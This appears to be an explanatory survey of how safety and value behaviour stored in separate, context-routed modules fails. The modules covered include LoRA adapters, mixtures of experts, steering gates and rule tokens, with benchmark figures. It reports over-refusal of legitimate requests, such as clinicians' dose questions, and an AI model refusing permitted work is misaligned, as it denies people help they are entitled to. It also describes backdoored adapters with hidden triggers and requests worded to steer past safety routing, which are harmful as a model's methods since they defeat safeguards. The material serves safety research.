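# When an AI model's values are kept in separate modules and chosen by context: how this fails

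## What does it mean to store a model's values in separate modules?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by passing the text so far through many layers of numerical weights. Developers first train it to predict text. In a later stage, called alignment training, they train it to refuse dangerous requests, keep to a policy or respect the norms of a group. Most systems store the results of alignment training in the same weights they use for everything else. Some systems store part of the results in separate modules, which are active for some inputs and idle for others.

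A value module is a separable part of a system that produces some aligned behaviour and acts only in some contexts. The router is the mechanism that selects which module acts on an input. It can be a learned gate inside the network, a classifier, a similarity search or a fixed rule that a programmer wrote.

"Values" here means dispositions that show in behaviour. A model that reliably declines to help with a poisoning has a value against it, but this doesn't tell us what the model believes. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used a similar definition to study about 308,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence a response, judging from the response alone. It found 3,307 values, many of them tied to a setting. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up when people asked for relationship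 advice, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about disputed events. Whether a system stores its values in modules depends on how someone built it, and transcripts cannot settle that, because a single set of weights can also produce behaviour that varies with context.

Usually, a model handles every request with the same aligned weights, whether the user wants a cake recipe or a nerve agent. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) describes how safety training therefore changes behaviour on all inputs and often lowers performance on unrelated tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. Training can also affect behaviour in unexpected ways. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to act, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when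 emotional topics come up, and so might develop a broader habit of protecting itself from blame.

Modules are one way to contain such effects. *Palette* (2026), a design that relaxes refusals for authorised professionals, lists the intended benefits: each module has a documented scope, and developers can update it separately or remove it without changing the base model. However, if a behaviour is stored in a removable module, the model lacks that behaviour whenever the module is absent.

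### Four places where a module can sit

An adapter is a small set of added weights, which the system stores apart from the base model and loads to change its behaviour. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Take one weight matrix W₀ of the base model, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W₀ alone and learns two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r is tiny compared with d and k. The adapted layer then uses

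W = W₀ + BA

so that an input x yields W₀x + BAx, the base model's output plus a correction. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model on which Hu and colleagues tested the method, the matrices are up to 12,288 wide. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. Because the method can also skip most of the matrices, the trainable share can fall to 0.01% of the model, and the file shrinks from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 then need about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

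Switching adapters means subtracting one product BA and adding another, so a system usually chooses an adapter once per request, or once per user if an operator ties adapters to accounts. The router can be just that account setting, or it can be a similarity search. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that compares each query with examples of known tasks and blends the adapters that suit the closest ones. *CLEAR* (2026) computes a single number per request that turns one safety adapter up or down. If someone permanently merges an adapter into the base weights, it acts on every input, and the result is ordinary fine-tuning.

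A mixture of experts builds the selection into the network itself. A conventional "dense" model applies the same parameters to all inputs, whereas a mixture of experts, as *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) puts the contrast, activates only a subset. Each such layer holds many sub-networks, the experts, along with a small learned router. For every token the router scores all the experts and keeps the k with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum over those k experts,

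y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where x is the network's internal representation of the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. Implementations differ in how they compute the weights. In the version that *RouterInterp* (2026) sets out, the router converts its scores into shares across all experts and then drops the low ones. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it picks first and computes shares among the winners.

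A mixture-of-experts model chooses experts for each token at each layer. According to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses 4 experts per token. A 200-token question therefore involves 4,800 routing decisions before the model begins its answer. The experts acquire any specialities during training; nobody assigns them subjects such as medicine. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) explains that many designs also include shared experts, which process every token. A behaviour stored in a shared expert does not depend on context.

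"Expert" can mean either a separately trained specialist model or a component of a mixture-of-experts model, and the two are easy to confuse. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to imitate them all. That final model is a mixture of experts, but its experts are not those specialists, and no router chooses among the specialists at run time.

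A steering vector changes a model's behaviour without adding new weights. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a direction in these activations that goes with a behaviour. For refusal, they can average the activations on requests the model refuses and subtract the average on requests it answers. Adding the resulting vector while the model runs makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. The vector has no built-in router, so someone has to supply a rule, a setting or a classifier that decides when to apply it, either once per request or again at each token.

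A memory bank is a store outside the model's weights. It might hold written policies, rulings on past hard cases, or notes on what a community accepts. When a request arrives, the system searches the store, usually for the entries closest in meaning to the request, and puts what it finds into the model's context with the request. This search is the router, and it runs once per request or several times in a long task. Each user or group may have a separate store. Retrieved entries are text, so they make a difference only if the model follows them.

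Mixtures of experts are the most established of the four in large models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 routed experts and one shared expert in each mixture-of-experts layer, and it activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. Mistral also describes its open-weight Large 4, from October 2026, as a mixture of experts. Developers choose this design to add capacity without a matching rise in computation, not to keep values separate. Adapters are also common. Dhasade and colleagues count more than 2,300 public adapters for Llama-2-7B alone, serving a wide variety of tasks.

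Adapters that carry safety behaviour are mostly research designs. Examples include *Palette*, *CLEAR* and *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), which treats safety as one more domain, like medicine or law, and gives it an adapter. Commercial assistants routinely retrieve facts and user preferences from external storage, but memory banks of norms and steering vectors that switch on by context are still largely research ideas. Much of the evidence about value modules therefore comes from prototypes, or from systems whose makers divided them up for other reasons.

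### A question about a drug dose

Suppose a system has three value modules on top of a base model. The medical module makes the model give clinicians exact figures, but respond more carefully when someone may be at risk. The security module makes it refuse to help with weapons, poisons and break-ins. A general module covers everything else. A user writes that they are a nurse and asks how much of a common painkiller is an overdose for an adult.

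Askell and Carlsmith discuss nearly this case, and their answer depends on the deployment. With no instructions from the operator (the business that runs the service), the model should probably share the information, perhaps with a caveat. If the operator says it serves intensive-care teams, the model should be more willing to share. If the operator warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable, the model should likely decline. A coding assistant should hesitate and point to better resources. The right module depends on facts that aren't in the question, so a router that receives only the question cannot choose correctly in all four deployments.

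The simplest failure is misrouting, in which the router activates a module that does not fit the input or fails to activate the one that does. For example, the router might classify a nurse's question about an overdose as one about poisoning and activate the security module, so the nurse gets a refusal. It is worse when a person who means harm writes in a clinical tone and receives the medical module's frank answer.

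The router can also choose correctly when the module itself is bad. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe backdoors, which leave a model's behaviour normal until an input matches a hidden trigger, such as a particular word, a topic or even a whole template. An attacker may only need to publish a tampered adapter for others to download. The nurse would notice nothing, but another user whose message happened to contain the trigger would get the harmful answer.

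If a system blends modules, two that each passed their own tests may be unsafe in combination. For example, a medical module may supply precise figures and a general module a readiness to help anyone, while the blending dilutes the caution that accompanied the figures. *Palette* acknowledges that closely related domains or conflicting safety preferences may need a further mechanism to resolve the conflict. A system that uses a memory bank can instead fail by retrieving the wrong entry. The bank may contain the right policy on overdoses, but the search returns an entry on doses for pets or an outdated version of the policy.

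If the question is instead about a herbal sedative that none of the developers thought about, no module exists for it, which is called a coverage gap. The router will pick the nearest module or none, and the response then depends heavily on the base model. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) offers some evidence of this from a design that generates an adapter for whichever safety policies an operator selects. Switching a policy off lowered safety scores in its category, but in some categories, including violence, the model stayed safe because its original training had already taught it to refuse.

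Spill-over is the opposite problem, in which work on one domain changes behaviour in others. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) warns that an adapter that teaches a model a specialist field can leave the combined model without its refusals. Its example is medicine, where the added knowledge could make a harmful answer more effective. The model might answer the nurse's question well but also answer a request on an unrelated subject that it should refuse.

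A fixed rule avoids some of this but may refuse people who have a good reason to ask. *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources, screens the clinician's text before the model starts and refuses questions about doses, including lethal doses. It refuses only if the text contains both a sign of a request and a sign of a hazard, because a drug name with a number may just be part of a patient's history. The rule made no errors on 21 held-out test inputs, but that is a small sample of the ways people phrase things. *Aletheia* would probably refuse the nurse whatever their job. Its designers accept this because they consider a wrong dose the most harmful output the system could give.

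### How studies score these failures

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that refuses everything scores 100%, so studies also measure over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses two sets of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, of 962 and 214 prompts, and counts evasive replies as refusals. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found an average over-refusal rate of 11.9%, with no significant correlation between how often a model carried out harmful instructions and how often it refused harmless ones.

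An average refusal rate can hide the variation between kinds of question that matters most for a modular system. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 8.0% of the questions in one medical image test and 99.4% in a test of rare-disease diagnosis. The paper calls this a refusal rate, but the questions were legitimate medical ones, so by the definitions above it is over-refusal. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the same model refused three of 610 mental-health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests in a clinician's voice, which is roughly the nurse's position.

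A faulty router could produce this pattern, but so could uneven training of a single set of weights. Okonkwo and colleagues found that 87% of the refused items in one text benchmark got an empty response, which is consistent with a block that acts before the model generates anything.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores it at three levels. The first requires a classifier to judge the reply harmful, the second also requires the reply to be coherent, and the third also requires it to score at least four out of five for being specific and on topic. Figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same level. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give the attack success rate, because a garbled reply is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

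## How do systems built this way choose a module?

People who build modular systems usually start from the fact that safety rules differ by user, country and product. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a topic may suit adults but not children, and that one country may ban what another allows. A bank may want its assistant to refuse medical questions, while a health service needs one that answers them.

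The simplest way to switch rules is to write them into the prompt. Peng and colleagues object that models follow such instructions inconsistently, and that long lists of rules use up context. Training is more dependable, but it changes the whole model. Besides the alignment tax, this makes maintenance harder. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a paper from Apple, notes that the developer has to retrain and redeploy everything when a new threat appears. A separate guard model that screens requests is easier to update, but if it is as large as the main model, it roughly doubles the computation.

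Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUMA* that when people disagree about values, a single model trained on everyone's answers drifts towards an average that fits no group well. This average often reflects the norms of rich Western democracies because of imbalances in the training text and among the people who rate answers.

The information a router needs to choose a module depends on the rule. For a rule about weapons, it may need only the request, but for a rule about children it also needs the user's age.

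### A threshold on the model's activations

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) present CAST, a method that adds a refusal vector only when a condition holds. When they added the vector on every request, a small Qwen model refused nearly everything, including 96.4% of harmless instructions.

Besides the refusal vector v, CAST uses a condition vector c, which marks a kind of prompt, such as harmful ones. At a chosen layer with activations h, the system computes

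h′ = h + f · α · v

where α sets the strength and f is either 1 or 0. To set f, the system takes the part of h that lies along c and measures the cosine similarity between that part and h itself. If the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ, f is 1 and the model gets the push towards refusal. Otherwise f is 0 and nothing changes.

To find the condition vector, Lee and colleagues had another language model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, 4,050 in all. They paired each with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks. They recorded the activations for both groups, subtracted the mean, and took the direction along which the data varied most. They then searched over layers, thresholds, and which side of the threshold should trigger a refusal, and kept the combination that best separated the two groups. For the model Hermes 2 Pro,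 the resulting rule was to check the similarity at layer 7 and refuse if it was below 0.048.

The system makes this check once, as the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, the system adds the refusal vector at every token of the answer. If it doesn't hold, the system doesn't check again, even if the answer turns out to be harmful.

The test used 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless Alpaca instructions on seven models. Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.3% of the harmful prompts before steering. With the steering vector always on, it refused 98.0% of them but also 91.8% of the harmless ones. With conditional steering, it refused 83.3% of the harmful prompts and 2.4% of the harmless ones. Across the seven models, refusal rates with conditional steering ranged from 70% to 91% on harmful prompts and from 1.8% to 6.8% on harmless ones.

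Conditions can also work like rules in a program. An operator can tell the model to refuse if a prompt concerns hate speech or legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which could suit a health assistant. The reversed rule also worked on subjects that Lee and colleagues had left out when they built the vectors, such as gambling and malware. It worked better when the permitted subject was unlike the others, so restricting a model to hate speech was more effective than restricting it to legal opinions. Rules that add refusals and rules that remove them sometimes interfered with each other.

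Lee and colleagues warn that the method is very sensitive to its settings. Useful thresholds lay between 0.0 and 0.1 for the model Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, so an operator who changes the base model has to search for a threshold again.

A later test suggests that even a careful search may not be enough. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied CAST to two newer models using CAST's own search procedure, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.9% to 1.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. The gate had classified many maths questions as cases for refusal.

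One plausible reason is the choice of harmless examples. Lee and colleagues drew them from Alpaca for both building and testing the gate, and a maths problem doesn't look much like an Alpaca instruction. A gate trained to separate two groups may respond unpredictably to a third kind of input. In the tests by Kwon and colleagues, the damage was much smaller on a benchmark of ordinary instructions, where the win rate fell from 50.0% to 37.8% on Llama and to 47.9% on Qwen. Kwon and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and someone else might have tuned CAST better, but the result fits the sensitivity that Lee and colleagues had reported themselves.

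The same tests included two of CAST's successors, AdaSteer and SafeSwitch. AdaSteer varies the strength of the push instead of switching it on and off. It kept Llama's maths score nearly intact, at 71.8%, but cut Qwen's to 7.4%. SafeSwitch uses a trained probe to determine when to intervene. It preserved maths on both models but made them comply less often with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On XSTest, a benchmark of such prompts, Llama's compliance fell from 93.6% to 78.8% and Qwen's from 96.8% to 74.4%.

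ALTSTEER's own gate instead measures how closely the activations align with the model's refusal direction, averages this over all layers, and fires if the average is positive. With this gate, GSM8K scores stayed within half a point of the originals, but the gate failed to fire on about 24% of harmful prompts on Llama and 19% on Qwen. The model's original training still covers many of those prompts, and Kwon and colleagues chose the cautious setting because most requests in real use are harmless. A version that checked only one layer fired on every harmful prompt on Qwen, but also on nearly all the harmless ones.

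ALTSTEER also changes what happens after the gate fires, steering first towards refusal and then, as the answer proceeds, towards a safe alternative. On Llama, the share of harmful requests that received a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. But the share of all offered alternatives that contained something unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. So a module can let some harm through even when the router activates it correctly.

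Another successor does away with the threshold. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, learn a matrix Δ and add Δh to the activations, where

Δh ≈ 0 for harmless prompts, and Δh ≈ r for harmful ones,

with r as the refusal vector. They first collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the directions in which these have almost no component, known in linear algebra as the null space. They allow Δ to respond only to those directions, so it has almost no effect on the harmless sample. Within that limit, they fit Δ so that it turns harmful activations into r.

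This gives a mathematical reason for leaving harmless prompts alone, which a hand-set threshold lacks, but the reason applies only to prompts whose activations resemble the sample. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) instead computes a separate strength for each token, which lets a developer see which words triggered the steering. It reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models, using MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, to measure lost ability. AlphaSteer's losses were largest on Qwen2.5-7B.

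### A gate that scales a safety adapter

The designs so far push a model towards behaviour it already has. *CLEAR*, which turns a safety adapter up or down for each request, trains both the adapter and the gate that controls it. In each adapted layer the model computes

h′ = (W + gΔW)h

where W and ΔW are the base weights and the adapter's correction, as in LoRA, and g is a number between 0 and 1. At g = 0 the model is exactly the original, and at g = 1 the adapter acts at full strength.

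The gate is a small neural network with fewer than a million parameters. The system runs the user's prompt through the model with the adapter off. The gate averages the activations from three of the later layers and produces g, and the system keeps that value for the whole answer.

Training used about 262,000 labelled examples, split almost evenly between safe and unsafe. Some were deliberately confusing, such as harmful requests in innocent wording and innocent requests that sound harmful, and these were weighted more heavily. The loss also penalised the gate whenever an unsafe prompt did not score clearly above a safe one. The adapter was trained only on unsafe prompts paired with safe replies, so the system relies on the gate alone to stop the adapter from affecting ordinary requests.

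The comparison used the same data to fine-tune all the weights and to train an adapter that is always on. Both methods act on every input. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and the first column gives the share that got a harmful answer.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Safe XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.25% | 2.8% | 75.06% | 66.76% |
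| All weights fine-tuned | 2.00% | 10.8% | 66.34% | 63.86% |
| Adapter always on | 0.00% | 6.4% | 66.72% | 64.18% |
| CLEAR | 0.50% | 4.8% | 73.46% | 63.62% |

CLEAR gave nearly the same protection as the always-on adapter and lost only 1.6 points on maths, compared with the adapter's 8.3. On MMLU the gate brought no benefit, and CLEAR scored slightly below both alternatives. The gate must have opened at least partly on some harmless exam questions, because with g at zero the model would have matched the original exactly.

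On a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR again kept more maths ability than the always-on adapter, scoring 41.6% against 38.2%, with the original model at 46.5%. But CLEAR refused 9.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 4.8% for the original model and 4.4% for the always-on adapter, so conditional safety training doesn't guarantee less over-refusal.

*CLEAR* also measured how well the gate separates safe from unsafe prompts in Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.78 in the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.96 in the one with 7 billion. But the average scores were still close together. On a scale from 0 to 1, unsafe prompts scored only 0.09 higher than safe ones in the smallest model and 0.24 higher in the largest.

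Even so, harmful answers on HarmBench fell to 2% or less at every size. The gate separates the two groups so weakly that it may be leaving the adapter partly on for both. The Qwen comparison doesn't include an always-on adapter, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from routing rather than from the adapter alone.

Results also depend on how the gate is trained. When the developers trained Gemma's gate with a plain classification objective, harmful answers rose from 0% to 3.25%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 9.6% to 14.4%. *CLEAR* acknowledges that a harmful prompt can bypass the adapter entirely if it gets a low score, and that unfamiliar styles of attack may cause this. All its tests used single requests to fairly small models.

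It did test one kind of adaptive attack, which makes small changes to the model's internal activations. Depending on the layer, the attack succeeded on 0% to 18.4% of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 31% to 54% for the always-on adapter. In that test CLEAR had an extra defence that used the gate score to correct suspicious activations, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of routing alone.

Apple's Disentangled Safety Adapters work on a similar principle but leave the base model's computation untouched. A small network runs alongside the model, reads its activations and produces its own scores for the next token. The system mixes the two sets of scores,

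λ · (base model's scores) + (1 − λ) · (adapter's scores)

and a safety classifier sets λ. In the tested version the classifier works as a switch that brings in the safety adapter only when it judges the input unsafe. According to *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, this improved results on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, by 93%. The model kept 98% of its performance on a conversation benchmark, and the alignment tax was 8 percentage points lower than with standard safety fine-tuning.

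The classifier can add very little computation because it reuses work the model has already done. On Qwen2.5-7B, it detected unsafe requests with an AUC of 0.93 and added less than 1% to the computation. A separate guard model the same size as the base model reached 0.90 and doubled the computation. On Mistral and Gemma models, the separate guard did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.94 compared with the classifier's 0.93.

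### Rules that the operator switches on

A gate trained to recognise "harmful" requests applies a single definition of harm, whereas MOSAIC is meant for cases where the rules vary. Each rule is a set of control tokens, which are learned vectors that the system places in front of the user's request as if they were words. The model's weights stay fixed. To apply the rules on alcohol and betting, the system inserts those two sets of tokens, and it lifts a rule by leaving its tokens out. With five tokens per rule, a rule for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model consists of about 20,500 numbers.

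MOSAIC gets its active rules from outside, for example from an account setting that marks the user as a minor, and has no learned router. This avoids guessing a user's age from a message, but it relies on the operator having the right information.

Making rules work together is harder. Five rules give 31 possible combinations and ten give 1,023, so training on every combination soon becomes impractical. Peng and colleagues instead set a fixed amount of training data for each combination size (single rules, pairs, triples and so on) and divide it among the combinations of that size. The model learns to refuse requests that break an active rule. For all other requests, it learns to give each possible next word the same probability as it would without the tokens, which is meant to reduce over-refusal.

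Peng and colleagues wrote 2,500 requests about addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex that mainstream models answer by default, so that a refusal would have to come from the added rule. Ordinary safety benchmarks would be a poor test because aligned models already refuse most of the requests in them. The researchers also added 500 neutral requests, and GPT-5 judged the replies.

With five tokens per rule, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.8% of the requests it should have refused when one rule was active, and 100% when four were. Over-refusal fell from 4.3% to 1.8%. When the rules were written into the prompt instead, correct refusals fell from 76.7% with one rule to 44.5% with four, and over-refusal rose from 10.2% to 13.9%. These figures support the complaint about written instructions, at least for small models.

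An adapter fine-tuned on the same task also did well, giving 99.4% correct refusals with one rule and 98.9% with four. MOSAIC's main advantage over it was therefore in over-refusal, which stayed above 6% with the adapter. Part of MOSAIC's improvement with more rules may come from the test itself, because when four of the five subjects are off limits, only one sensitive subject is left for the model to refuse by mistake.

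Combinations worked only because the tokens had been trained together. When Peng and colleagues trained each rule separately and then combined them, performance dropped to around 50% with two rules and 33% with three, roughly what one would expect if only one of the active rules worked at a time. The researchers describe one set of tokens dominating while the others have little effect.

Peng and colleagues could still add new rules later. Starting from two rules, they kept the existing tokens fixed and trained tokens for a third. The rate of correct refusals went from 99.8% to 99.4%, and over-refusal fell. Adding two rules, together or one after the other, gave similar results. These experiments covered at most five rules on two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A company with hundreds of policies would have far more interactions to test.

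### Adapters chosen by the user's profile

CuMA (Cultural Mixture of Adapters) is meant for questions on which groups of people disagree. Sun and colleagues think that a single model that learns from all of these groups undergoes what they call "mean collapse".

Suppose two groups answer a question differently. Treat each group's answers as a bell curve, with one centred at μ₁ and the other at μ₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the groups' shares of the data. The single bell curve that best fits everyone has its centre at

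μ = π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂

which is the weighted average. If the groups are equal in size and far apart, few people hold the average view. With a distance of δ standard deviations between the centres, the average answer is about 2·exp(−δ²/8) times as common as a typical answer from either group. At δ = 6 that is about 2%. The fitted curve is also much wider than either group's, which corresponds to a model that hedges.

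The mathematics is sound, but it depends on the single bell curve. A language model can give high probability to two opposite answers and little to anything in between, and it can answer differently when the prompt describes the user. Sun and colleagues present the bell curve as a simplified stand-in for a real model, so the case for mean collapse depends on their experiments.

CuMA turns a person's profile, including age, gender, country, education and religion, into a sentence, such as one about a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand. A separate, fixed model converts the sentence into a list of numbers. At each layer and for each token, the router combines these numbers with the model's own activations, scores eight adapters and uses the two that score highest. The choice depends on both the question and the person asking. The router and adapters first learn from people's recorded answers and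 then, for open-ended replies, from preferences between responses.

One test used answers from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. The model received a person's profile and had to predict their answer.

| Qwen3-8B, World Values Survey questions | Correct predictions | Distance from real spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
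| Original model | 31.7% | 0.385 |
| Original model, told to adopt the profile | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 45.5% | 0.223 |
| HydraLoRA, which routes by question only | 45.4% | 0.279 |
| CuMA | 50.6% | 0.188 |

The last column measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from how people answered, so lower is better. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

When Sun and colleagues removed the profile from the router but left it in the prompt, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 47.1%. Blending all eight adapters instead of picking two reduced it to 48.1%. Different groups shared 76.4% of the selected adapters on maths problems, but only 18.2% on survey questions. Two random picks of two adapters from eight would share 25% on average, so the router gave groups mostly the same adapters for maths and separated them slightly more than chance on survey questions, where values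 were at stake.

CuMA also handled new profiles well, meaning unseen combinations of attributes such as age and education. In a test that Sun and colleagues describe as zero-shot, its accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 48.1%, while HydraLoRA's fell from 45.4% to 36.2%. However, the model had trained on other people from the same countries, so the test is weak evidence of how it would handle a country missing from the data.

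When GPT-4o compared open-ended answers, it chose CuMA's over the original model's in 78.2% of cases on one dataset and 76.8% on another. Those versions of CuMA had also been trained on rewards from a GPT-4o judge, which could inflate the scores. Versions trained on people's recorded preferences instead did nearly as well, at 77.5% and 74.5%.

### Does a profile stereotype its user?

A profile describes the groups a person belongs to. An elderly Thai Buddhist may hold different views from most elderly Thai Buddhists, but a system that selects values by profile could still give that person the majority's views. The prompt for the survey test goes beyond routing by telling the model to be a person with the listed attributes.

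Sun and colleagues use "stereotyping" more narrowly, for models that predict a group's most common answer but miss the spread of opinion within the group. CuMA captures that spread better than its rivals. But a system can reproduce a group's range of opinion quite accurately and still be wrong about an individual. CuMA's best prediction of a person's answer was wrong about half the time.

The open-ended tests don't settle the matter either, because a stereotyped answer could score well. The GPT-4o judge is given the profile and decides which reply better suits such a user, taking into account the values the profile implies. The judge did agree with people's actual choices in 83.3% of cases on one dataset and 89.8% on the other, so its verdicts largely match real preferences. Five human experts also reviewed 100 samples and mostly agreed with the judge, but they checked whether replies matched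 the survey's picture of a culture, so they too were assessing fit to a group.

A model that ignores a person's profile still seems to give them somebody's values, often those of a rich Western country. This point could be used to defend CuMA, but it is a stronger argument for letting people state their own preferences than for inferring preferences from religion or age. Users can correct a preference they have stated, but they may never learn that a profile has changed their answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may be incomplete, inaccurate or unavailable for privacy reasons. They suggest that future systems might infer demographics implicitly, which would make a wrong profile even harder for the user to notice.

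CuMA is also meant for only some kinds of values. Sun and colleagues treat safety as a matter of consensus, where the right answer doesn't depend on who asks. Minors are an exception, which is why MOSAIC has rules on alcohol and betting.

### What each router has to know

These designs would treat the nurse who asks about a painkiller overdose differently. CAST, CLEAR and Apple's adapters would judge only the message, so a false claim to be a nurse would have the same effect as a true one. With MOSAIC, an operator that had verified the nurse's job could leave out the rule on overdoses. CuMA's profile has a field for employment, but its router was trained to predict opinions and preferences, not to decide who may be given information about lethal doses.

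| Design | What the router receives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional activation steering, from Lee and colleagues | Activations at one layer as the model reads the prompt | A fixed threshold separates the prompts to refuse from all others, including unfamiliar kinds |
| *CLEAR* | Activations at three layers, from the user's prompt only | The prompt reveals how risky the request is, and the risk stays the same throughout the answer |
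| Disentangled Safety Adapters | The base model's activations | A classifier can recognise unsafe inputs from what the base model has already computed |
| MOSAIC, from Peng and colleagues | A list of active rules from outside the model | The operator knows the user's age, location or role, and which rules follow from it |
| CuMA, from Sun and colleagues | Activations for each token, plus a demographic profile | The profile is correct, and it is a good guide to the person's values |

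## What happens when the router chooses wrongly?

A routing mistake does harm only if the module that ends up acting handles the request badly. The harm therefore depends both on how often the router errs and on how the wrong module behaves. Split all requests into domains, such as medicine and security. The share of requests on which the system fails is then

F = Σ_d p(d) Σ_m r(m | d) f(m, d)

where p(d) is the share of requests that come from domain d, r(m | d) is the chance that the router picks module m for one of them, and f(m, d) is how often module m fails on requests from that domain. A failure can be a harmful answer or a needless refusal.

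Take some invented numbers as an illustration. Suppose the router picks the right module for 95% of requests. The right module fails 1% of the time, and a wrong one fails 30% of the time. Then

F = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245

or 2.45%. Only one request in twenty goes to the wrong module, but those requests account for about 61% of the failures. Coverage gaps add more. If 2% of requests fit no module and the system fails on 40% of them, the total rises to about 3.2%.

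These averages mean little for someone who can choose the route, for example by wording a request so that it reaches an unsuitable module. That person's requests fail 30% of the time, however rarely the router errs with everyone else. The table, which leaves out coverage gaps, shows what a developer gains by halving one number at a time.

| Change | Average failure rate | Failure rate when the user controls the route |
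|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45% | 30% |
| Right module fails half as often (0.5%) | 1.98% | 30% |
| Router errs half as often (2.5%) | 1.73% | 30% |
| Wrong module fails half as often (15%) | 1.70% | 15% |

The overall failure rate can also be low while one domain's is very high. Suppose a single domain accounts for a tenth of all requests and all of the router's mistakes. Half of that domain's requests would then go to the wrong module, and its failure rate would be 15.5%, while the overall rate stayed at 2.45%. Real mistakes probably do cluster, because some kinds of requests are harder to route than others. Harmful requests in a clinical tone, for instance, are hard to route, and misrouting them is dangerous.

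### How accurately do routers pick adapters?

A router's measured accuracy can be very high. *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes a system built from several LoRA adapters, in which a router gives each request one of four labels and routes it accordingly. On 6,448 examples, the router chose the correct label 99.12% of the time. Most of its 57 mistakes confused general chat with personal-assistant tasks, the two most similar classes. But the examples came from the adapters' own training data, and *Macaron-V1* cautions that the figure does not estimate how well the router would generalise. In a separate check, the router was right on all 24 turns of three conversations that alternated between two specialists, but 24 turns are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

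Shekar and Krishnan (2026), in *Adaptive Minds*, tested a router on more varied requests. The base model reads a short description of each adapter and picks one, without a trained gate. With 30 adapters, it made an acceptable choice on 98.3% of 60 hand-written queries, compared with 31.7% for simple keyword matching. Some adapters overlapped, so the researchers accepted any that suited the query.

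Those queries contained clear hints, such as the word "regex" in requests for a regular expression. Shekar and Krishnan then tested the router on 100 queries from each of six existing test sets. In four sets, the queries usually contained typical cue words, and the router chose the matching adapter 93% to 97% of the time. The fifth set consisted of plain English questions meant for an adapter that writes database queries in SPARQL, and the router chose that adapter only 23% of the time. This figure is uncertain because the paper also gives 95% for what appears to be the same test and doesn't explain the difference. The sixth set contained everyday requests, such as finding a flight, meant for an adapter that writes instructions to other software. The router chose that adapter 1% of the time.

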